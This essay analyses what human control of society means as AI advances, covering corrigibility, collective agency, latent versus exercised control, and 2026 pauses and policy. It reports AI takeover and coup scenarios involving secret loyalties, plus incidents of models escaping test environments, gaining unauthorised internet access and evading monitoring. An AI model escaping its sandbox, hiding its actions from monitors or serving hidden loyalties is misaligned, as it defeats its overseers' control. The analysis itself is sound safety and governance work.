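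The definitions in *Human Control* suggest that this neutrality has limits. One can check obedience without knowing what is good for anyone, but vigilance and caution both depend on what the human truly values. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this difficulty, since anyone who already knew a person's values could build a system to pursue them. Similarly, an observer needs no theory of welfare to see whether a ministry carries out an order, but judging whether voters ask for changes when they have reason to requires some idea of what counts as a reason. People's own informed view of how their lives are going is probably the least controversial standard. The control-based definition therefore needs some standard of this kind, though not a full account of the good society.

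### Correcting in time

A society can notice a harm, choose the right remedy and still act too late. Chin and colleagues compare this to a doctor who rightly prescribes antibiotics but can't obtain them until the infection has spread.

Suppose hospitals let an AI system decide which patients to admit, and it sends home too many people with rare illnesses. Noticing the pattern takes 6 months, deciding what to do takes 18, and putting human staff back in charge takes 12. Meanwhile, the hospitals are dismissing the staff who used to make these decisions. After 24 months, too few are left to train replacements, and the practice can no longer be reversed.

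The correction takes 36 months in total, which is 12 months too long. The table shows what would happen if the country shortened only one step.

| Step | Time it takes now | Longest it could take if the other steps stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticing** | 6 months | No solution, because the other steps already take 30 months |
| **Deciding** | 18 months | 6 months |
| **Implementing** | 12 months | No time at all, which is impossible in practice |

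Speeding up the decision is the only single change that could solve the problem, and it would have to cut the time from 18 months to 6. Better monitoring, a popular remedy, would not be enough by itself. The country could also spread the savings, for example by noticing in 3 months, deciding in 12 and implementing in 9, but that adds up to exactly 24 months and leaves no margin for delay.

A power to suspend would help more. If the government could halt the dismissals as soon as someone noticed the pattern, it could take its 18 months to decide without the hospitals losing more staff. Even if the dismissals started again during the 12 months of implementation, the hospitals would lose staff for only 18 months in all. But the government would sometimes suspend practices that turned out to be harmless.

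Faster adoption leaves less time for correction. If the practice became entrenched after 12 months instead of 24, noticing the problem and implementing a correction would take too long even if the government decided instantly. The easiest way to decide faster is to consult fewer people. A country could speed up its corrections by leaving them to a small committee, but its citizens would then have less say in where it was heading.

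### Two older versions of the idea

David Collingridge described the trap in the hospital example in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, it is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British Royal Commission thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can still change after they have spread, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he didn't expect to solve the problem. He called decisions that are easy to correct "corrigible", 35 years before Soares and colleagues used the word for AI systems. In the hospital example, his advice would be to lengthen the 24 months, perhaps by keeping some of the admissions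 staff. This costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so it makes sense only if being able to go back is worth the expense.

Karl Popper made a related argument about governments in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought it wiser to ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers couldn't do too much damage than to ask who should rule, as philosophers had since Plato. He valued democracy as a way to get rid of a government without bloodshed. This can work even if voters choose badly, as long as they can recognise a bad government once they have one and are able to remove it.

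Popper's test is close to a control-based definition in which the feature people can change is who governs them. It doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. In the hospital example, voters could remove the government in month 30, but the new ministers would have the same shortage of trained staff.

### Where the analogy fails

A society has no off switch, and shutting down is complicated even for a single AI system. Soares and colleagues ask what a system should do if someone presses the button while it is constructing a building. It could abandon its heavy machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or keep running for days while it dismantles what it had built. Carey and Everitt add that switching off a system in charge of an electricity network could be dangerous, and that a system that has outsourced work to other agents may continue to have effects after it stops. They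 write that a shutdown should ideally return control responsibly to the user.

To correct a society, people have to replace one arrangement with another while still meeting everyone's basic needs. No country could switch off its farms or power stations without disaster, so every modern society would fail a strict rule that every system must be safe to switch off. It is more reasonable to require that people can replace whoever or whatever runs the farms and power stations without interrupting the supply of food and electricity.

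A society also has no outside corrector like the programmers who test an AI system. Everyone who might correct a society lives in it, and many of them benefit from the way it works now. The analogy still partly holds because the parts of a society can correct one another. For example, a court is separate from the ministry it reviews, and a newspaper is separate from both.

Soares and colleagues want to build AI systems that never have an incentive to resist correction. They compare adding penalties for bad behaviour to fitting a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. Constitutions with separate branches of government work more like the modified toaster, since they assume that officials will want more power and give other officials a reason to stop them. A society probably has no better option, because nobody can design a population without such ambitions.

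Mutual correction fails if all the parts make the same mistake at once. Chin and colleagues argue that civilisation has been resilient partly because its many peoples and institutions fail for unrelated reasons. They cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for connecting businesses' software to large language models by late 2025. If the ministry, the court and the newspaper all relied on similar models, the court might miss the same errors as the ministry.

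The most difficult difference between the two cases is that a society shapes what its correctors want. The system a programmer is testing usually had no part in forming the programmer's wishes, but people learn what to want from families, schools, advertisements and, increasingly, AI systems. A rule against all such influence would forbid education. Carey and Everitt note that even a single AI could meet their formal conditions and still manipulate people about matters other than shutdown, provided that it did enough good to make up for it. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

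A narrower rule would target influence that protects a practice from correction, such as hiding its failures or preventing its critics from finding one another. Outsiders can look for this without deciding what people ought to want. But the rule would not cover a population that had gradually come to like its situation through entirely open influence. Such people might be fully able to change course but not want to, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they are satisfied or have simply adapted.

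### Would corrigible AI systems be enough?

People discussing the gradual disempowerment paper online have disagreed about whether society would remain correctable without further effort if every AI system were corrigible. One of them argued that corrigibility would solve the problem, because a truly corrigible AI works as an extension of its user, more like prosthetic legs than a sedan chair carried by other people. On this view, humans who use such systems grow more capable along with them and have no reason to lose influence.

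One of the paper's authors replied that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might not solve important collective problems in humans' favour. The author was uncertain, and thought the answer depended on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. The author gave the example of an arms race in which several states all have brilliant AI diplomats, who might negotiate an end to the race or might compete to make binding threats first. Another participant had suggested that AI systems loyal to particular people would naturally start working on disempowerment on those people's behalf.

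A simple case supports the author's view. Suppose ten companies each use a corrigible AI to run their business, and all ten owners would prefer a world in which humans made the main decisions. Any owner can switch off their own system, but an owner who does so alone will go bankrupt, so nobody does. The owners need an agreement they can enforce, and corrigibility doesn't supply one. It would make an agreement easier to carry out, because none of the systems would resist when the owners switched them off together. Smarter advisors might also help the owners agree on terms, so the disagreement is partly empirical.

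Corrigibility to an owner can make a society harder to correct. If the government decides to break up a company, the owner can tell the company's AI to fight the decision with lawsuits, lobbying and advertisements, and a corrigible AI will obey. Whether corrigible systems keep a society correctable therefore depends on who can correct them. Carey and Everitt suggest that some form of democratic control over AI systems may be better, although they warn that people could also make inappropriate requests through a democratic process.

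## Whose steering counts?

It isn't clear who would lose control if humanity lost control of its future. Humanity as a whole has never elected a government or adopted a rule for making decisions, so anyone who uses the control-based definition has to choose P, the group of people who must be able to steer society.

### Is humanity an agent?

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophy paper comparing organisations with AI systems, List (2021) gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has beliefs about how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three. List and Philip Pettit had argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that companies, governments and churches can meet them too. *A Constitutive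 Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that the book counts something as an agent if and only if it meets all three conditions.

To decide whether a group qualifies, List asks whether we need to treat it as an agent to explain what it does. Economists explain a company's behaviour by assuming that it wants profit, and political scientists have modelled the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't qualify, because nobody would explain what they do by assuming a shared purpose. A group can qualify even if its members disagree a lot, as they do in most states.

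Humanity probably fails this test. We can explain rising carbon emissions by what households, companies and governments want, and adding that humanity wanted a warmer planet wouldn't improve the explanation. Chin and colleagues, however, think that anything able to set goals can be in control, including a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. They suggest that the United Nations acted on humanity's behalf when it set the Millennium Development Goals. They also say that humanity behaves in some sense like a single entity, although it sometimes goes to war with itself.

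People can steer together without forming a single agent. List gives the example of a strike, in which the workers remain separate agents but can jointly produce a result such as higher wages. Governments similarly acted together to ban CFCs. But humanity lacks a procedure for settling what it has decided when people disagree, and the choice of procedure can change the decision.

Suppose AI systems set the rents in a country, and everyone agrees the government should step in only if the systems are overcharging and officials could do better. Three equal-sized groups of voters disagree about the facts.

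| | Are the systems overcharging? | Could officials do better? | Should the government step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Group B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Group C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for stepping in and a majority rejects the conclusion. The government therefore steps in if the country votes on the reasons, and does nothing if it votes on the conclusion. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always give complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent combination of opinions and treats all voters and all questions alike. A company or a court gets around this by adopting a rule, such as voting only on the reasons. Humanity has no such rule, so "what humanity wants" often has no definite meaning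 until somebody specifies who is deciding and how.

### Twelve owners

In a hypothetical country of ten million people, seven million of them adults, AI systems run the farms, factories, power stations and police. The systems reliably obey a board of twelve owners, any seven of whom can order a change and see it happen within weeks. The country still elects a parliament, but the police enforce only the laws the board likes. The owners pay everyone else a comfortable income.

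| Who must be able to steer | Steering fails when | The country with twelve owners |
|---|---|---|
| **Any group of humans** | No group of humans could change the society's course | Passes |
| **Existing states** | Governments could not change it | Fails, unless the owners are the government |
| **A majority** | Most adults could want a change and not get it | Fails |
| **Every person, to some minimum degree** | Some people have no influence at all | Fails for everyone except the owners |
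| **Everyone affected, including future people** | Decisions shape the lives of people who have no say in them | Fails |

If steering by any group of humans counts, the country easily meets the requirement, since seven people can redirect it faster than any democracy could. The main argument for setting the requirement this low is that it identifies what would be new about AI. History has had plenty of tyrants, but no society has yet run without humans making its main decisions. Critch and Krueger's idea of a "prepotent" technology, which no group of humans could stop, has a similarly low bar. The drawback is that a country can meet this requirement even when the other 9,999,988 residents have no say in its direction.

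To rule the country out, the definition has to require that every group containing more than half of the adults could get its way, even if everyone outside the group objected. Requiring only that humanity as a whole can steer is too weak, because humanity includes the owners, who would order any change that all ten million people wanted. By that test, every dictatorship has been under its people's control, because the dictator is one of the people. Requiring that "a majority" can steer has the same loophole, because some majorities include all seven owners. Real democracies fall a little short of the every-majority requirement, since their constitutions protect some things from simple majorities.

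States are attractive candidates because they meet List's conditions for agency and already have procedures for deciding. But whether the country passes would then depend on a formality. If the twelve owners declared themselves the cabinet and other governments recognised them, the state would be steering again, though nothing would have changed for the residents. A deeper problem is that a state might steer without any humans. List regards a group agent as distinct from its members and suggests that we can see one as an AI system built out of people and institutions. A state that replaced its officials with software could still have beliefs, goals and the means to act on them, and it might steer extremely well. Anyone who chooses states therefore has to add that humans must steer them.

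If the definition requires that a majority be able to steer society, it must also specify which majority. A majority of one country's voters can seldom redirect the world economy, and there is no global election. A majority standard also overlooks people who are always outvoted. If 30% of a country speaks a different language and the other 70% votes as a bloc on every issue that concerns this minority, the standard is met even though the minority never steers.

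This is a reason to require that every person have some influence. A workable minimum is that at least one group could get its way with the person's support but not without it, since hardly anyone can change anything alone. Six owners need a seventh to get their way, so each owner meets this minimum. The other residents don't, because no number of them can replace the missing owner. In an ordinary election every voter meets it, including members of the outvoted minority, even though the groups that would need their votes never form in practice. The minimum therefore has to be higher, but influence that differs from person to person is hard to reduce to one threshold.

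Someone might go further and include everyone a decision affects, whether they live in the country or not. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this is circular, because we often can't tell whom a decision will affect until we know what the decision is. He thought that the principle, taken seriously, would include nearly everyone in the world in nearly every decision. Future people are affected too, but they can't vote, strike or complain yet, so requiring that they share in the steering would condemn every society that has ever existed. A milder requirement is that people alive now leave their successors able to steer. The twelve owners would fail even this if they programmed the police to obey their written instructions for ever.

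### How a dozen people might take control

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. They describe three ways AI could remove this need. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Developers could build secret loyalties into the systems they sell, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to develop weapons, plan strategy and break into computers until nobody could stop them.

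These are forecasts about systems much more capable than the ones armies have used, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. But in all three cases the AI does what some human wants, so people who worry only that AI will escape human control would find nothing wrong with these cases.

The remedies differ too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend checking AI systems for hidden loyalties, sharing access to the best systems among several parties, and buying the AI for critical services from independent suppliers. They also want rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup. A military system that refuses a president's illegal order slightly weakens control by "any group of humans", because it is less obedient to a human, but it protects the majority's ability to steer society.

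The conflict can run the other way if a government puts all advanced AI under one small committee so that somebody can shut down a dangerous system quickly. Humans would be less likely to lose control altogether, but the committee would be more likely to end up like the twelve owners. People who design such policies need to decide which loss worries them more, and they can't decide that from the goal of "keeping humans in control" alone.

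### Losing power to AI systems

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, considers what would happen to humans if AI systems seized power for themselves, and distinguishes three forms of disempowerment:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over humans. Power over others isn't always illegitimate. A basketball coach decides how the players train and where they play, but does so with their consent and for their benefit.
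- **Incapacitation:** people lose the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming relationships.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

A society can suffer one of these without the others. The residents of the managed utopia described by 80,000 Hours are disenfranchised, but they have food, friends and meaningful lives. Bales thinks the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

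The residents of the country with twelve owners would probably say they had been disenfranchised, but on Bales's definition humanity has not been, because he means the species and counts "the dictatorial whims of a single human" as human influence. The residents do suffer something like domination, but by the owners. Whether they also suffer incapacitation depends on whether the owners keep paying them. Bales mentions that some humans might use AI to disempower the rest, but sets this aside to focus on takeover by AI.

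In a footnote, he observes that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a democracy losing it. He doesn't pursue the point, but it is a good test of the candidate answers. Suppose that a dictator's automated police stop obeying him, a neighbouring democracy's automated police stop obeying its elected government, and no other human can command either force. If steering by any group of humans counts, both countries have suffered the same loss, because each has gone from some human control to none. If a majority must be able to steer, only the democracy has lost anything, because the dictator's subjects couldn't steer before either.

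Most people would side with the majority view here, and some would even be glad that the dictator was gone, at least if the police became kinder. But the other view has some merit. Dictators grow old, quarrel with their allies and occasionally change their minds, and several dictatorships have become democracies after the ruler died. A society run by software that no human can command might have fewer such opportunities for change. The dictator's loss of control could therefore matter to his subjects, even though they never shared in that control, because they might lose one of their few chances of gaining some.

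### Could AI systems belong among those who steer?

All the candidate answers so far include only humans. Chin and colleagues would also count an AI system as able to be in control if it pursues goals consistently enough, whether or not it is conscious. Their claim is only about ability, which doesn't entitle an AI system to steer society, just as it doesn't entitle the twelve owners to steer their country.

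List separates two reasons for giving rights to something that isn't human. It may matter in itself, or its having rights may serve the interests of those who do. A university can own buildings and sign contracts for the second reason, because this helps it educate people, who matter in themselves. List calls such rights derivative and thinks AI systems could have them too, if this served the interests of those who matter. These rights wouldn't make AI systems part of the group that steers society, just as a university's right to own buildings doesn't give it a vote. The case for including them would be stronger if an AI system were conscious and mattered in itself, which List takes seriously in principle but calls very hypothetical.

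Even then, having interests wouldn't be enough to give an AI system a say in how society is steered. Animals and infants have interests, and societies usually protect them by law without giving them a vote. But infants are excluded only until they grow up, and animals are excluded because they can't understand political decisions. It would be much harder to justify excluding an AI system that had interests of its own and could understand and argue about the decisions affecting it. Excluding millions of such systems would resemble denying women the vote.

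If AI systems counted as members of society, the definition would refer to members instead of humans. An AI majority might then outvote humans every time, and the society would still count as steering itself. It would count as misaligned only under the original wording.

Counting the members would also become difficult, because people can copy software. In a country with seven million human voters, a company could start eight million copies of one system in an afternoon. If the copies always voted the same way, they would decide every election. Each human would still have the minimal influence described above, because a group one vote short of a majority could in principle need that person. But no human's vote would change a result. If the company had trained the copies to share its goals, it would control the country.

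A country could prevent this by reserving half of the votes for humans, no matter how many copies exist, or by giving all copies of a system a single shared vote. To justify either rule, it would need a view on how much a human's interests count compared with an AI system's, and on whether eight million identical copies have more at stake than one.

### Does the choice depend on a theory of justice?

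A description of who can steer need not say who should. Seven of the twelve owners can change the country's course, and six million voters can't. A supporter and an opponent of the owners could both accept this as a fact. They would disagree about whether it is a failure that the voters can't steer.

Someone who counts steering by any group of humans commits to very little about justice, because they don't have to decide how power should be divided. But they still have to explain why human control matters so much if it doesn't matter which humans have it. They could reply that people can reason with, outlive or overthrow other people, but may not be able to do the same with AI systems. On that view, control by a few people is valuable mainly as a step towards control by more people, which already favours the broader answers.

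Choosing a majority, or every person, means taking a position on who is entitled to political power. That position is only one part of a theory of justice, and people can reach it from different starting points. John Rawls included equal political liberties among the basic rights that a just society must guarantee. A utilitarian, who cares only about total welfare, might support majority rule because it helps people remove bad governments. Both could say that the twelve owners' country has failed and still disagree about taxes, inheritance and how rich the owners should be allowed to become.

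The commitment grows as the group gets larger. Including everyone affected requires deciding how much weight future people should have against people alive now, and whether a foreigner who breathes smoke from a factory across the border should have as much say as a citizen whose job depends on the factory. Specifying P then becomes difficult without most of a theory of justice, and the control-based definition loses much of its advantage over a standard-based one.

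## Does control that nobody uses still count?

The group that must be able to steer a society, whoever it includes, may go for years without changing anything. Suppose AI systems run a country's railways and the voters never ask for a different arrangement. They might be happy with the trains and able to change the arrangement whenever they like, or they might have lost that ability without noticing. Nobody could tell which by watching the trains. Voters who could still change the arrangement have latent control, meaning control they could use effectively but aren't using. Control that they actually use to shape how the railways run is called exercised control.

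### Having a power and using it

In the 1950s and 1960s, Robert Dahl and other political scientists studied power mainly by recording who got their way in particular decisions. In *Power* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes criticised them for missing conflicts that never come up for decision. In the second edition (2005), he admitted that he had been wrong to equate power with its exercise, and described it instead as a capacity that its holder may never need to use.

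Peter Morriss, in another book called *Power* (1987), calls this mistake the exercise fallacy. He also warns against the vehicle fallacy, which is to equate power with whatever gives it to someone, such as money, weapons or a legal title. Tanks give a general no power if nobody will drive them. The political scientist Keith Dowding thinks resources can be a fair measure of power if they are compared with other people's, but he accepts Morriss's distinction between ability and ableness. People have an ability if they could do something in suitable conditions, and ableness if they can do it in their actual conditions. A trained pilot with no aircraft has the ability to fly but not the ableness. Latent control has to be a kind of ableness, because a legal power to take over a service gives little control once nobody knows how to run it.

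The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of a cowboy who lets his cattle wander as long as they keep roughly to the right path. If one strays, he rides over and turns it back. When none stray, he does nothing, but he still controls the herd because he would step in if one did.

Unused power is also central to Pettit's theory of freedom. Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow. He defines freedom as the absence of domination, and a person dominates others by having unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. If a master's unused power makes a slave unfree, then citizens' unused power over their government presumably matters too. The theory also gives a reason to object to the managed utopia, since its residents depend on the continuing goodwill of systems they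 can't check.

Counting unused control also has an awkward consequence, because a government that could switch off any AI system in the country might dominate everyone who relied on those systems, even if it never switched one off. Pettit answers that the people subject to a power should control it in turn, for example through courts and elections.

### Why a contented society need not intervene

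If only exercised control counted, a society would have to keep changing things in order to stay aligned. A country that fixed its worst problems and then left its institutions alone for ten years would count as misaligned. Counting interventions would also favour badly run societies, because they have more to correct. And it would leave out cases where unused control still affects decisions, such as when a minister drops an unpopular plan because she knows that voters can remove her.

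David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, has a further reason to value control that people aren't using yet. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he agreed that humans should keep control so that they can decide later whether they like what is happening. People can hold this view without knowing what they will want to change.

### How unused powers decay

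But people can lose a power while they aren't using it. In 2000 the United States decided to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads and needed a classified material called Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and nearly all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the production line and followed the old method, but the material came out wrong. They eventually found that the original version had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered. Recovering the skill took several years and tens of millions of dollars. The government could wait that long, but a country that had to take its hospitals back from an AI system might not be able to.

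Besides skills and knowledge, people need an alternative to switch to. If every rival supplier has closed, a government can still cancel its contract for a company's AI system, but it has nothing to replace the system with.

Legal powers can survive all of this, because nobody has to maintain them. The British monarch can in theory refuse to approve a bill passed by Parliament, but the last to do so was Queen Anne in 1708. Duvenaud fears that humans could become the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they don't understand, and he asks how kings who once owned everything became figureheads with very little freedom to act. Part of the answer is probably that a king who always follows his ministers' advice eventually lacks the independent staff, information and supporters he would need to do anything else.

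Two twentieth-century cases show how hard it is to tell from outside whether an unused power still works. In 1990 King Baudouin of Belgium refused, as a matter of conscience, to sign a law permitting abortion. The government declared him unable to reign, the ministers signed the law themselves, and parliament restored him to the throne within two days. In 1975 the governor-general of Australia, who represents the monarch there, dismissed Gough Whitlam, a prime minister with a majority in the lower house. No governor-general had ever dismissed a national prime minister, but Whitlam left office and lost the election that followed. Both powers existed on paper and had long gone unused, but only the Australian one took effect when it was used.

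A society can have latent control without exercising it, so disuse doesn't show that control has been lost. Having the legal right to steer society, however, doesn't prove that people still can. Exercising control provides evidence of latent control and practice that helps preserve it.

### When a shared power is real

A group has real latent control over some feature of its society if, should that feature go wrong by the members' own lights:

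- enough of them would notice
- they could agree on a change
- they could act together to make the change
- the action would work.

These conditions adapt the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening to a group that has to coordinate. In Duvenaud's forecast, democracies fail the last condition. He expects voters to notice that AI threatens their jobs and to elect politicians who promise to keep humans involved, but he thinks competitive pressure will leave those politicians with no policy that works.

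All four conditions have to hold when people try to use the power, and some powers disappear at that moment. The philosopher C. B. Martin described electrical devices that change whether a wire is live whenever something touches it. If such a device cut the current at the slightest touch, the wire could be live all day and nobody could get a shock from it. Baudouin's right to refuse was rather like that, since it lasted only until he refused. A government could have a similar kind of power over an AI company that obeyed every order but would move its computers abroad as soon as a party that wanted to close it led in the polls.

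### A switch that five companies share

Acting together can be the hardest condition to meet, even when people agree. Suppose five companies are developing AI faster than they can make it safe, and only a pause by all five would help. Each can switch off its own training. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to a single company.

| | The other four all pause | At least one of the others continues |
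|---|---|---|
| **This company pauses** | 10 | 0 |
| **This company continues** | 8 | 6 |

Every company would most like all five to pause. But if q is the probability that the other four all pause, pausing is worth 10q on average and continuing is worth 8q + 6(1 − q), so a company should pause only if q is above 0.75. A company that thinks each rival is 90% likely to pause, independently of the others, puts q at 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so it will continue. All five could reason this way and continue, even though they all want a joint pause and trust one another fairly well.

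Inspections could solve this problem by raising each company's confidence in each rival to just over 93%. They wouldn't be enough if continuing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, because a company would then do better by continuing, no matter what the others did. Even if it were certain that the other four would pause, it would pause only if continuing carried a penalty of more than 2.

In Morriss's terms, the five companies have the ability to stop together but not the ableness. Critch and Krueger's test for an unstoppable technology assumes that everyone has agreed to try, so this technology would still count as stoppable. The control-based definition should be stricter and count a shared power as missing until its holders have some way to coordinate. The companies are still far better off than people facing a technology that no agreement could stop, because they may lack only a treaty and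 some inspectors.

### Testing a power before an emergency

A society can check some of its latent control by running drills. A tax office that relies on an AI system could switch it off for a week every year and have its staff do the work. The staff would find out which records they can't read and which skills they have lost, and the practice would help preserve some of their skills. But everyone knows when a drill will end, so people with a stake in the AI system have little reason to resist it. A drill can therefore show whether an action would work, but it gives little evidence about whether people could agree to take it.

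A partial reversal, such as permanently returning one region's tax decisions to human staff, is a harder test because somebody loses business or influence. The result can still mislead if the region borrows experienced staff from elsewhere, because ten regions trying this at once might fail even if each could have managed alone.

The best evidence of control is that people have used it under pressure, when they had to overcome real opposition or accept real losses to make a change. But this evidence goes out of date. A governor-general dismissed Australia's prime minister in 1975, but that doesn't prove one could do it again. A country that once closed down a dangerous industry may since have become dependent on another.

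### Whose control did the events of 2026 show?

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies warned in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that companies could soon automate AI research and that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the most advanced AI development deliberately. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out, they were asking for preparations to act later and not for an immediate slowdown. They wanted latent control, which they believed nobody yet had.

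The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, so some of them already had great influence over the pace of their own companies. They didn't agree on much beyond the request. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one OpenAI researcher didn't know what form the tools should take. A Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

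Soon afterwards, in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed previously unknown flaws that they found. In a separate review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research discovered further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI could halt its own training when it wanted to, though the flaws give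 reason to doubt that it would always notice the need.

Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company would put off the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January. Diario TI, in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, reports that he presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's shares, listed only eleven days earlier, rose 16% on the day of the announcement, UA.News' Chinese edition reports, although investors had other good news too. Investors evidently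 didn't punish the delay at once, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic could hold back if doing so threatened its survival.

Both companies decided for themselves when to pause and what would justify resuming. If steering by any group of humans counts as human control, the pauses are modest evidence of it. They aren't evidence that a majority of the public could have ordered a pause or prevented the companies from ending one.

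They also aren't evidence that the companies could all stop together. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), a news report from September, says that the leading developers could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way of a coordinated effort. The law may be another obstacle. UA.News notes that a slowdown agreed between competitors could count as an illegal cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. Rules that protect customers from companies acting together could therefore also prevent the companies from slowing down together.

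Amodei wants legislation to solve the coordination problem. Under his proposals, as Diario TI describes them, regulators could block the training of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. He would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency. Such a law would create the penalty that the five companies in the example needed, and would move some control from companies to the state.

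The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September includes no such penalty. The law firm Baker Botts lists its four layers of protection in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026): companies monitor their models, internal teams check the monitoring, outside auditors check it again, and a committee of independent directors reviews the results. These layers could help people notice problems, but none of them commits the companies to slow down. The accord is also voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". CNA reports in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first review by the board committees by the end of January 2027. The accord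 mostly shows that companies have control over their own models and that the government is encouraging them to use it.

Trump's administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping AI legislation, which could mean that it has latent control over the companies and prefers not to use it, or that it couldn't restrain them if it tried. It does keep some options open. Jay Clayton, who heads its AI task force, said in October that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) describes the task force as considering mandatory incident reports. But a government that couldn't restrain the companies might behave much the same way, and might also prefer to call its position a choice.

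The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, would give the government a formal power to order AI shutdowns. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, large developers would have to preserve the technical means to limit or shut down their systems, and the secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use those means after certain incidents, such as unintended AI behaviour that caused ten deaths. The company would carry out the order, and officials could inspect the result.

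The bill would settle who may give the order, but it would leave the other conditions in doubt. Officials could act only on incidents they knew about, and one of the triggers for an order is an AI system hiding its actions from monitoring. Adam Thierer, a policy researcher quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough in an emergency. The bill also may not cover unreleased models, even though it followed an incident in which experimental OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Anadolu's summary, it applies only to companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least 500 million dollars a year from it.

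The public's control is the hardest to assess. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which half of US adults said that AI development should be paused. Development continued, but that doesn't show that the public lacks control, because voters are divided and haven't yet tried and failed to get a pause. Their control would be much better tested if a large majority wanted a pause for several years and voted for it, but the companies wanted to carry on.

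## Does steering through AI advisors and delegates still count as human control?

People lose control of their society when they fail to notice a problem, don't know what to do about it or can't act together. Capable AI could help with all three. An AI advisor recommends what a person should do, while an AI delegate acts or negotiates on the person's behalf. If everyone had good advisors and delegates, ordinary people might steer society better than they ever have. But if people approve whatever their AI systems suggest, it becomes hard to say whether they or the systems are steering.

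### The optimistic case

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued for optimism in an online discussion of the gradual disempowerment paper. He assumes that developers have solved "single-single alignment", meaning that an AI system reliably does what the one person it serves wants. He expects people to ask such systems how various ways of organising companies and governments would turn out, and to reject any that looked likely to leave all humans powerless. Greenblatt doesn't think this requires much altruism or coordination, because shareholders, board members and voters all have selfish reasons to keep their power. If a few organisations went wrong anyway, he argues, everyone else could stop them through the courts. He finds it especially hard to believe that very powerful people wouldn't ask for advice until their own organisations had already deceived them.

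He turned this into a proposal in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025), a post he says he wrote in about an hour and a half. Every person would have an aligned AI representative as capable as anyone else's. It would invest their money competitively and warn them if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. It would also tell them when they seemed to be making a mistake by their own standards. Greenblatt thinks this would resolve most of the problem if people got these representatives before they lost their power, though he isn't sure that would happen in time.

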